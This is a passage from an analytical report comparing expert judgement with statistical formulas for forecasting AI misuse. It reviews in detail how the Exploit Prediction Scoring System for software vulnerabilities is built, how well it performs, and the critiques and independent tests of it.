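A formula can therefore be useful even when it is fitted to little or no outcome data. Somebody who knows the field has to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, and experts are good at that. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated each case's overall severity. Those ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the coded features predicted survival.

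This is encouraging for a field with as few records as AI misuse. A bank could list five things that make a customer a likelier target for voice-cloning fraud and add up each customer's scores on them before it had any confirmed cases. For some factors, however, it may be hard to settle whether they raise or lower the risk. A skilled attacker might get more out of AI than a novice, or have less need of it.

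A sum of this kind also gives a ranking, not a probability. Correlation, the measure used in all these studies, ignores the general level of the predictions, so an expert who rates two customers at 2% and 4% gets the same correlation as one who rates them at 20% and 40%. Dawes defends the measure by arguing that most social decisions are comparisons, such as which applicants to admit. That holds for deciding which payments to check first, but not for estimating the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost more than $1 billion next year. To turn a ranking into a probability, the bank needs a base rate, which requires recorded outcomes.

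### The broken leg

In his 1954 book, Meehl describes a case where an expert should obviously overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a professor is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, so an expert who knows about this one has a high C in the lens model.

This is a good reason to depart from the formula because the fact is easy to check, nearly decisive, and not already reflected in the formula through some other cue. Most exceptions that experts make are weaker. For example, an interviewer who thinks a candidate has an unusual spark has no comparable way to prove it.

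Experts overuse the exception partly because a formula's failures are more memorable than the many ordinary cases it gets right. Dawes describes people who object to a formula by recalling someone it got wrong, such as a person with a modest test score who went on to earn an advanced degree. A formula's mistakes are also easy to see. One veterans' hospital stopped using Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors", although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better than the rule.

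Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80% of the time. An expert who overrules it because of a real broken leg turns a wrong answer into a right one, but overruling it in an ordinary case lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 20%. Overruling the formula therefore improves accuracy only if more than three in eight overrides are real broken legs. In the lens model, an expert who starts from the formula and adjusts it by hunches unrelated to the outcome lowers the consistency. If consistency falls from 1 to 0.7, the accuracy in the earlier example falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

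Analysts of AI misuse do sometimes learn facts that justify overriding a formula. For example, an analyst may learn that a criminal group has begun selling a voice-cloning kit aimed at one bank's customers, which last year's complaints could not show. It is sensible to write down in advance which kinds of fact justify an override, and to record how the overrides turn out. Dawes recommends a similar record to clinicians who trust their own judgment, because it makes failures as easy to recall as successes.

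### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly. They set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those relationships through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

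Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in the price. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasters fail it too, since highly educated specialists did no better than people who read the newspapers. The two conditions are connected because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience provides accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable.

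The lens model studies are in some tension with the second condition. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each case improved their judgment, but telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help. However, the learning studies averaged only about 100 trials, while chess masters need something like 10,000 hours of practice. People may learn slowly from outcomes alone, which is a problem for anyone who sees only a few cases a year.

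The two conditions need checking even when an expert is confident. People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut, and a little consistent evidence can make them very sure. Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated" expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at similar-looking ones. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

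Formulas can do better than people when regularities are weak, because they detect faint patterns and apply them every time. Kahneman and Klein list the conditions for using a formula as confidence in the choice of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Dawes's equal weights reduce the need for similar cases with known outcomes, but they give only a ranking.

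### Testing AI misuse against the conditions

Formulas and experts both need stable relations between cues and outcomes. Only one year of tagged FBI complaints exists, so nobody can yet check whether its patterns hold the following year. They may well not, since each new generation of AI models changes what a fraudster can do cheaply.

Outcomes are hard to establish even for fraud, the most frequent kind of misuse, because victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. A fraud investigator may therefore have excellent intuition about which payments are suspicious but none about how many of them involve AI. An investigator asked to forecast next year's AI-related losses is moving from a practised task to an unpractised one, and Kahneman and Klein expect overconfidence in that situation. Similarly, a biologist learns from years of quick feedback in the laboratory to judge whether a procedure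 will work, but gets no feedback there on whether anyone will try to use it as a weapon.

Prevention makes the feedback worse, because a bank that blocks a payment or an AI company that closes an account may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Dawes describes a similar problem for admissions officers, who see their chosen students succeed and credit their own judgment, though the course itself may have caused the success. A formula fitted to the same records would be based on the same distorted outcomes.

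The number of cases varies widely by type of misuse. Dawes's rule counts all cases, but for a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases with the rarer result is a better guide to how many cues a formula can use. The 4,356 investment fraud complaints from 2025 that mention AI would be enough for a formula with many cues, if the tags were reliable. The 16 ransomware complaints would be enough for one cue at most. There are no cases of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons, so a formula cannot be fitted and experts have had no outcomes to learn from. Experts can still use Dawes's method to rank scenarios by adding up agreed warning signs.

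### Adversaries who adapt

Criminals, unlike students whose grades are being predicted, have good reason to stop doing whatever gives them away. In the lens model, an adversary who changes tactics changes how strongly each cue predicts the outcome, so G, the match between a forecaster's weights and the true ones, falls for anyone who still uses the old weights.

When attackers adapt, a formula with equal weights loses less accuracy if a cue becomes more or less important than if it reverses direction. Consider a formula that adds two unrelated cues with equal weights, and assume the best possible formula still scores 0.60 after attackers adapt. If one cue comes to matter twice as much as the other, the old formula scores 0.57. If one cue stops mattering, it scores 0.42, the same as the inconsistent judge in the first example. If one cue reverses direction but stays as strong as the other,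 it scores zero. Clumsy spelling used to be a fair sign of a scam email. It is a weaker sign when fraudsters can have a language model write for them, and it would become a sign of an honest email if scam emails became better written than honest ones.

Experts have the same problem, because intuition consists of recognising patterns from the past. But they can read about a new tactic and work out its consequences before it appears in any data. This is a reason to keep people in charge of watching for changed conditions, as Kahneman and Klein recommend. They also warn that people tend to become less vigilant once a formula is making the judgments.

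Experts can develop skill even against an intelligent opponent. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because better moves reliably improve the chances of success in both. But poker players see the result of a hand within minutes, and the rules never change. A forecaster of AI misuse may wait years for a result, and new models keep changing what attackers can do.

A formula's consistency can become a weakness when attackers can test it. A fixed rule for screening payments gives the same answer every time, so a fraudster can vary the amount or the payee until a payment goes through. This weakness matters much less for a forecast of annual losses, which attackers may never see and have little reason to defeat. The usual remedy for changing tactics is to refit the formula often, as is done with EPSS, a model of software exploitation. Refitting needs a steady supply of new outcomes,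 which is available for software flaws but not for the rarer kinds of AI misuse.

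## How the Exploit Prediction Scoring System works and performs

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. It covers every publicly listed flaw, and its developers can check thousands of its predictions every month. The model forecasts hostile acts by people who adapt, but it does not forecast AI misuse because it does not account for whether attackers use AI.

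### More flaws than anyone can fix

When someone reports a security flaw in software, it usually gets an entry, known as a CVE, on a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The list had more than 318,000 entries in June 2026, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement from Empirical Security, the company that now develops EPSS. About 69 new entries arrived each day in 2022, and about 180 each day in the first quarter of 2026.

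Fixing a flaw usually means installing a patch, which takes staff time and can interrupt a service. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%. Attackers ignore most flaws, however. Of the 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022, sensors had detected attempts to exploit 12,243, or 6.4%, over the previous six and a half years. A company that knew which flaws attackers would choose could probably keep up with fixing them.

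### CVSS, a formula that experts wrote

For many years the usual guide to what to fix first has been the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw, each answer has a number attached to it, and a formula combines the numbers. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, write out the formula for version 3, the most widely used. For a flaw that affects only the component it sits in, it is:

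Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10

The first four letters stand for how the attacker reaches the flaw (over a network or only by touching the machine, for example), how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file. C, I and A stand for the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. If anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw, without a password or a user's help, and take complete control of the system, the flaw's exploitability is about 3.9 and its impact about 5.9, which gives a base score of 9.8. Many flaws fit this description and therefore score exactly 9.8.

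The CVSS formula comes from expert opinion. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), members of the CVSS working group described a set of real flaws and sorted them into five levels of severity. They set a target range of scores for each level, then looked for an equation that would put the flaws in the right ranges and produce sensible scores for the rest of the 2,592 possible combinations of answers. To test the equation, Mell and colleagues asked 12 members of the group to judge the 66 combinations that cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. On average, the equation's scores were 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that agreed fully with the experts, and the largest gap was 0.40 points.

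CVSS is therefore a model of the judge, like the ones Goldberg built of his psychologists, and it closely reproduces its judges' ratings. It applies the same weights every time, but the people who answer its questions are less consistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 users rated flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings.

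The equation for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) base score contains no data on attacks. According to its specification, the base score does not measure overall risk, but Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) that organisations used it as though it did. The payment card industry required businesses that handle card data to fix every flaw scored above 4.0, and in 2019 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to fix flaws rated high or critical.

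### The first version of EPSS

The 2019 paper by Jacobs and colleagues presented the first version of EPSS, which was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. They collected 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018. According to records from security companies, attackers had used 921 of them (3.7%) within 12 months of publication. The researchers began with 3,587 candidate variables and dropped the rare and uninformative ones. Security experts then removed others that seemed to reflect quirks of the data. That left 53, from which a statistical procedure selected 16. Seven identify the software's maker, two concern exploit code (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), six describe the flaw, and one counts the references in the CVE entry.

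The model is a logistic regression, in which each characteristic adds a fixed number of points or takes some away. The researchers worked through the example of BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that the US National Security Agency had warned about. The calculation starts from −6.18, which on its own corresponds to a probability of about 0.2%, and adds:

- 2.44 because the software is Microsoft's
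- 2.00 because attack toolkits include working exploit code for it
- 1.50 because someone has published exploit code
- 2.42 for its ten references
- 0.57 because it lets an attacker run code
- 0.23 because an attacker can use it remotely

The total is 2.98, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−2.98) converts to a probability of 95.2%. This was the model's highest score for any flaw in the year after its data ended. Without the two entries for exploit code, the probability would have been 37%.

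### How version 3 produces a score

Jacobs and colleagues' 2023 paper on version 3 is the developers' fullest account of a later version. Version 3 again scores CVEs, so it gives no score to flaws that nobody has made public. It predicts whether any attempt to exploit a CVE, successful or not, will be recorded in the next 30 days. The records come from four organisations that run intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. For each CVE and each day, the developers record a 1 if any source detected an attempt and a 0 if none did. These sensors detect only some attacks, so a 0 does not prove that there were none.

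The model has 1,477 inputs for every CVE:

| Kind of input | Number |
|---|---|
| Maker of the affected software | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Keywords in the description | 147 |
| References in the CVE entry, by type | 17 |
| Answers to the CVSS questions | 15 |
| Inclusion in security testing tools | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
| Inclusion in public lists of notable flaws | 3 |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 |
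| Age of the flaw | 1 |

Fifteen of the inputs are the expert assessments behind CVSS, but EPSS uses attack data to set their weights. Most of the inputs identify the software's maker, but the category with the most influence on the score is published exploit code. The number of references listed for the vulnerability is the most influential single input.

The model combines the inputs with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts CVEs by a series of questions, such as whether anyone has published exploit code and, if so, whether an attacker can use the flaw remotely. Each group at the end of the tree gets its own estimate. The first tree's predictions are rough, so the procedure fits a second tree to the remaining errors, then a third, and so on for 65 rounds. Trees allow one fact to change the effect of another, which a plain weighted sum does not.

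The developers tested the model by training it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, scoring every CVE using the information available on 1 December 2022, and comparing the scores with the attacks detected over the next 30 days. This is a fair test of a forecast because all the outcomes came after the training data.

The scores were well calibrated. When the developers grouped CVEs by predicted probability, the share that attackers tried to exploit closely matched the prediction in each group. They also report a Brier score of 0.0162, where lower is better. Sensors detected attempts on almost 8,000 CVEs that month, about 4% of the total, so a forecaster who gave every CVE a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04.

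Analysts can also combine calibrated probabilities. If a server has 20 flaws with a 2% probability each, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. But the sensors may detect that attempt anywhere in the world, so this is not the chance that someone will attack that particular server.

FIRST, an international association of security teams that also manages CVSS, publishes new EPSS scores every day. Each CVE gets a probability and a percentile that ranks it among all CVEs. Most scores stay the same from day to day, but Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 677 changed each day. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have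 exploited.

### What the experts do

A working group of more than 170 people, including security practitioners, researchers and government staff, helps to develop EPSS. Version 1 gave the probability that a flaw would be exploited in the first year after its publication, but members pointed out that companies decide what to fix one patching cycle at a time, so the window has been 30 days since version 2. Members also suggested inputs and recruited organisations willing to share private attack data, but they do not set or adjust the score of any flaw. Dawes recommended a similar division of labour, but EPSS also has enough outcome data to estimate the weights.

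| Version | First daily scores | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 inputs, logistic regression, 12-month window |
| 2 | March 2022 | 1,164 inputs, gradient-boosted trees, 30-day window |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs, more sources of attack data |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack data from malware and from software on individual computers |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better detection of exploit code, improved fitting and calibration |

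Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over its two years of use. The company's post *EPSS* shows that version 4 changed the amount of work that goes with a given threshold, probably because of the added malware data. A security team that fixed everything above a certain probability would have seen its workload change as soon as the new version took effect.

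### Effort, coverage and efficiency

Suppose a company has a rule for deciding which flaws to fix. The developers of EPSS judge such rules by three percentages:

- Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. Statisticians call it recall.
- Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Statisticians call it precision.

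Efficiency equals coverage times the share of all flaws that attackers exploit (the base rate), divided by effort. A rule that picks flaws at random has coverage equal to its effort, so its efficiency equals the base rate.

Empirical Security's post on version 4 compares EPSS with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, using about 239,000 CVEs and the attacks detected over 30 days. The CVSS rule selects 50.7% of the flaws, or about 121,000, and catches 74.6% of the exploited ones (its coverage). Only about 6% of the flaws it selects, or some 7,000, were exploited (its efficiency). With its threshold set to give about the same coverage, EPSS selects about 6% of the flaws, or 14,000, with an efficiency of 47%. It therefore catches roughly as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule while requiring less than an eighth as many fixes. A random choice of half the flaws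 would have caught about half of the exploited ones, so the CVSS rule is about one and a half times as good as chance, and the EPSS rule is about twelve times as good.

Few companies could fix half of all their flaws in a month anyway. The 2023 paper by Jacobs and colleagues compares rules at an effort of about 15%, close to what the median company manages, and tests some simple rules of thumb as well:

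| Rule (December 2022) | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 2 | about 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| EPSS version 3 | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Every flaw that lets an attacker run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| Every flaw in CISA's catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Every flaw in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |

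The last two rules have the highest efficiency and are free and easy to follow. They are a good place to start for a company with very little capacity, but they miss most of the flaws that attackers use.

These figures all depend on the threshold, so the developers also use a summary measure that covers every threshold, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, one measures the efficiency at each exploited flaw on the ranked list, counting that flaw and everything above it, and averages the results. If a list has four flaws and attackers exploit the first and the fourth, the efficiencies are 100% and 50%, and the score is 0.75. On the December 2022 data, CVSS scored 0.051, barely better than the 0.04 or so that a random order would get. Versions 1, 2 and 3 of EPSS scored 0.300, 0.429 and 0.779. A neural network that the developers trained on the same inputs scored 0.737,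 slightly below the trees in version 3.

Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from 4 May 2026. On this scale a random guess gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The company doesn't name the measure, but its description fits the area under the precision-recall curve. The improvement is 23%, and it closes about a quarter of the distance between version 4 and a perfect ranking. Version 3's higher score of 0.779 doesn't show that it was better than version 5, because scores of this kind are comparable only when they come from the same flaws over the same period. Version 3 was tested on different attack data, and the proportion of exploited flaws was lower in 2026, which makes a high score harder to get.

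### Independent tests

All the performance figures so far come from the developers. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, and much of the attack data is private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Independent researchers have mostly used CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws as the outcome instead. The catalogue is much smaller, with 866 entries at the end of 2022, when the developers' sensors were detecting attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws a month.

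Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS version 4 on 38,368 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025. They used each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in CISA's catalogue. They then took the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, 1,919 flaws each, and counted how many CISA added to the catalogue in the next 180 days. Of the 40 flaws CISA added, 16 were on the EPSS list and 5 were on the CVSS list. A random list of the same size would have contained about 2.

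The CVSS list was partly arbitrary, because 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8 and the list had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the ties by publication date. Even the most favorable tie-breaking would have raised CVSS to only 9, so EPSS's advantage in 2025 did not depend on how they broke the ties.

In a repeat of the test on 15,141 CVEs from the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list contained 4 of the 11 flaws that CISA later added, and the EPSS list contained 3. The CVSS figure could have ranged from 1 to 5, depending on how ties were broken. Eleven flaws are too few to show that EPSS had lost its advantage, and over the two periods together the EPSS list contained 19 of the 51 flaws and the CVSS list 9. But in each period, more than half of the flaws that CISA added were on neither list.

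Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) were more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, concluding that it often fails to flag exploited flaws in advance. They looked up the monthly scores, from EPSS versions 1 to 3, of all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalogue. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% of the flaws had ever reached a probability of 50%, and 22.4% had no score.

The missing scores are a weakness, but 50% is an unreasonably high bar. If a hundred flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation and the forecast is exactly right, attackers will exploit about ten of them, even though none scored 50%. In the developers' test of version 3, a threshold of 8.8% gave 82% coverage. Still, the finding shows that a company that waits for a score of 50% will usually act too late.

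Koscinski and colleagues also examined 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024, 13 of which were in the catalogue. Of those 13, 12 had a CVSS score of 7 or more, while only one had an EPSS score above 10%. However, a company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have had to fix more than half of the 600.

The developers' results look much better than these partly because their test was easier. Sensors detected attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, but only 12,243 in the whole period since July 2016, so most of the flaws attacked that month must have been attacked before. Predicting that attackers will keep using a flaw is much easier than predicting which new flaw they will start using, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's test was closer to the second task. They also used a longer window and an outcome that only about one flaw in 1,000 met. EPSS's efficiency was 0.83%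 in their 2025 test, compared with 47% in the developers' figures for version 4. At equal effort, it still found about three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS.

### Severity and likelihood

EPSS predicts exploitation better than CVSS, but this is not simply a comparison of a formula with experts, because CVSS is itself a formula. CVSS is also meant to measure how bad a flaw is rather than how likely attackers are to use it. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis of about 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores that found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. EPSS also uses inputs that a CVSS base score leaves out, such as whether exploit code exists, and updates them every day. Unlike the formulas in the studies of parolees and students, EPSS has far more information than the method it is compared with, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of its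 advantage comes from the way it combines its inputs.

A company deciding which flaws to fix first needs to know how severe each one is and how likely it is to be exploited. Jacobs and colleagues advised in 2019 against multiplying the two scores, because CVSS scores only put flaws in order. A flaw with a score of 8 is more severe than one with a score of 4, but not necessarily twice as severe, so the product has no clear meaning. Multiplication works in the formula for losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks because the harm there is an amount of money. Jacobs and colleagues recommended fixing flaws that score high on both measures first, leaving those that score low on both until last, and deciding the rest according to the company's own systems.

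None of these tests asked security experts to estimate how likely a flaw was to be exploited in the next 30 days using the same information as the model, which would have been a fairer comparison. The nearest equivalent is the Exploitability Index, in which Microsoft has rated since 2008 whether attackers are likely to exploit flaws in its own products. Earlier studies cited in the 2023 paper by Jacobs and colleagues found that the index had limited success at predicting exploitation. Because it covers one company's software and uses four categories instead of probabilities, it is weak evidence about how well experts could do.

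## What exploit prediction misses, and whether AI misuse could be scored the same way

Critics of EPSS mostly doubt that it gives any warning of attacks. They look up how EPSS had scored flaws before attackers used them, usually taking the flaws from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

### Scores before the catalogue

CISA started the catalogue in November 2021, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). CISA adds a flaw only if there is evidence of attacks, a CVE number, an available fix, and some relevance to the US government or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must then fix the flaw by a deadline, usually within two weeks. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. The security company VulnCheck keeps a wider list of 4,599 exploited flaws.

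Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, looked up the EPSS scores of the 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more that CISA added to its KEV catalog between March 2023 and July 2024, when EPSS version 3 was in use. Of the 57 flaws dating from 2023 or later, 42 had low scores, mostly below 10%, up to their listing. Six scored around 36%, which Parla treats as the threshold for action by a company, and their scores jumped the day after CISA listed them. CISA listed four more on the day they became public, too soon for any forecast.

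Of the 33 older flaws, 31 had high scores beforehand, but this is weak evidence that EPSS predicted their exploitation. One of them, in Apache Flink, scored 90% for more than a year before CISA listed it in May 2024, but a security company had already reported widespread attacks on it in the winter of 2020–21. Parla concludes that EPSS mostly trails exploitation.

Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, reached the same conclusion about version 4. Her company, Nucleus, sells a competing threat rating. She examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing. Version 3 used catalogue membership as an input. If version 4 does too, scores should jump right after listing, and the jump doesn't show whether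 the earlier scores were reasonable.

Both studies start from exploited flaws, so they cannot show whether the probabilities were wrong. Suppose 200,000 flaws each have a 0.5% chance of exploitation, 2,000 each have a 50% chance, and every forecast is exactly right. Attackers will use about 1,000 flaws from each group, so about half of the exploited flaws will have scored 0.5%. A calibration check also has to count the low-scoring flaws that nobody attacked.

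A warning can also be useful at a threshold far below 36%. The flaw from December 2025 that scored only 3.5% a week after publication was in the top 5% of Martinuz and Ceravolo's EPSS ranking for flaws of that age. A company that fixed the top 5% would have fixed it about two and a half months before CISA listed it.

The developers of EPSS answered the general complaint about low scores in *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, a post from Cyentia, a research firm that supported EPSS until version 4. They note that CISA vets each flaw once, while EPSS estimates whether attacks will occur in the coming month. Just under 100 flaws in the catalogue had been attacked before but showed no attacks in September 2023. Low-scoring entries were also more likely to need local access or special privileges, or to have no published exploit code. The difference in timing explains low scores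 for old entries, but not for the 42 recent ones in Parla's sample, which attackers were exploiting around the time CISA listed them.

Fast attacks are harder to predict. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day of publication had EPSS scores below 10%. Much of what raises a score, such as exploit code and references, accumulates after publication, too late for an attack on the first day. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) found a median EPSS score of 73% for flaws that attackers were actively exploiting. But those scores were taken after the attacks, so they show that EPSS can detect exploitation but not that it can predict it.

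### What counts as an attack

Other criticisms concern what EPSS predicts. In a post for the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC, 2022), Jonathan Spring, who belonged to the EPSS working group, argues that "exploited in the wild" is a misleading description of this outcome. For version 2, he wrote, the phrase meant that an intrusion detection system had recognised an attempt to use the flaw over a network, on the premises of a customer of Fortinet or AlienVault, which supplied the data. These systems look for patterns called signatures, and only about 10% of CVEs had one, so attacks on the other 90% could not have counted.

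A model fitted to these records predicts what the sensors will detect. Spring guessed that the sensors were mostly in ordinary offices, many of them in North America. He considered EPSS suitable for such offices but not for hospitals, factories or infrastructure, and noted that it gave low scores to connected-device flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. He thought EPSS and CISA's catalogue might disagree simply because different victims face different attacks.

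The developers have since added suppliers and other kinds of attack data, but outsiders can't check how much of the gap this closes. More suppliers also don't guarantee coverage. Fortinet supplies data to EPSS, yet when Parla examined one Fortinet flaw in the catalogue, it had scored near zero for the six months since its publication.

EPSS also gives no score to a flaw without a published CVE record. Software makers usually learn of a flaw before it has one, and some weaknesses, such as a badly configured server, never get one. Zero-days, which attackers use before the maker or the public knows about them, often get a record only because someone has noticed the attacks. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, found that of 245 flaws CISA added to its catalogue in 2025, only about 83% had an EPSS score when a company would have had to decide how to respond. A company that sorts by score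 may treat the unscored flaws as low risk.

Paperwork delays add to the gap. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that had appeared in public, for example in a maker's advisory, but had no record on the CVE list.

### Estimating past exploitation

Spring later moved to CISA and, with Peter Mell of the US standards agency NIST, proposed a way to estimate which flaws attackers have already used. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) starts from the fact that EPSS does not raise a flaw's score just because its sensors have detected attacks on it. EPSS's developers chose this deliberately. In a reply that the paper reprints, they explain that when they tried adding past attacks as an input, the signal was so strong that the model gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including those that attackers would soon use. They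 say that EPSS "works best just below the obvious" and advise companies that have evidence of exploitation to act on it.

Mell and Spring divide the time since a flaw's first score into 30-day windows and take the EPSS score at the start of each, s₁ to sₙ. The probability that sensors have detected an attack at some point is then

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

LEV ("likely exploited vulnerability") combines a flaw's scores from successive 30-day windows into a probability that it has already been exploited. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16% in any of its 20 windows, but its combined probability of past exploitation is 70%.

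The "at least" sign in the formula is doubtful. Mell and Spring argue that attackers tend to reuse a flaw that has worked, so EPSS scores are too low for flaws with a history of attacks. But if the scores are right on average, they must be too high for flaws without a history. Each factor in the formula is supposed to be the chance that a flaw with no recorded attacks goes another month without one, so scores that are too high for these flaws will tend to make the result too high. Suppose 100 flaws each score 5% every month, and attackers use the same five each time. After 20 months they have used five flaws, but the formula gives each flaw a 64% probability, for an expected total of 64.

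Mell and Spring's totals also suggest that the formula overestimates how many CVEs have been exploited. Applied to all 273,979 CVEs with scores in January 2025, it implies that attackers had used at least 39,925 (14.6%). The developers' sensors had recorded attacks on 6.4% of CVEs by the end of 2022. Two more years of attacks account for some of the difference. Version 1 scores probably account for more, because they covered 12 months but the formula treats them as covering 30 days. Mell and Spring list dependence between scores and poor calibration as possible sources of error, and say the margin of error is unknown. They asked companies for data to test the formula.

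### Rules that combine EPSS, CVSS and the catalogue

EPSS leaves out known attacks, so several rules add them back. Mell and Spring suggest scoring a flaw at 100% if it is in a catalogue of exploited flaws, and otherwise at the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV probability. The result is closer to the chance that attackers have used the flaw or soon will, and no longer estimates the chance of an attack next month.

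Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, select a flaw if it is in CISA's catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and then drop it if its CVSS score is below 7. They tested the rule on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023, of which security companies had reported 90 as exploited.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
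| CVSS score of 7 or more | 16,182 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| In CISA's catalogue | about 105 | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| EPSS score of 8.8% or more | about 900 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 85.6% | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the combined rule is 18 times as efficient as CVSS. But the catalogue alone caught one more exploited flaw than the combined rule, with about an eighth of the work. The combined rule would have covered 94.4% of exploited flaws without its final CVSS step, which excluded eight of them.

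The test also favours the catalogue. Shimizu and Hashimoto used the catalogue and the EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the end of the period, so CISA had often listed a flaw because of the same attacks that the companies reported. The catalogue would have been much less useful to someone deciding earlier. In the combination, EPSS added seven exploited flaws that the catalogue lacked.

### Ageing models and altered scores

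EPSS scores change daily, but the model's weights stay fixed until the next version. Version 4 produced every score from 17 March 2025 to 14 June 2026. Empirical Security reports that version 3 declined slightly over two years but still easily outperformed version 2. The company's figures for versions 4 and 5 can't show how much version 4's performance declined with age, because version 5 also had better methods and data.

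Martinuz and Ceravolo's results allow a rough check on version 4 of EPSS. The share of later catalogue entries it caught fell from 16 of 40 in 2025 to 3 of 11 in early 2026, but if the true share had stayed at 40%, a result this low would occur by chance about 30% of the time. With scores from seven days after publication, the figures were 23 of 60 and 6 of 16, or about 38% in both periods. This evidence suggests that the model's performance held steady for about its first year.

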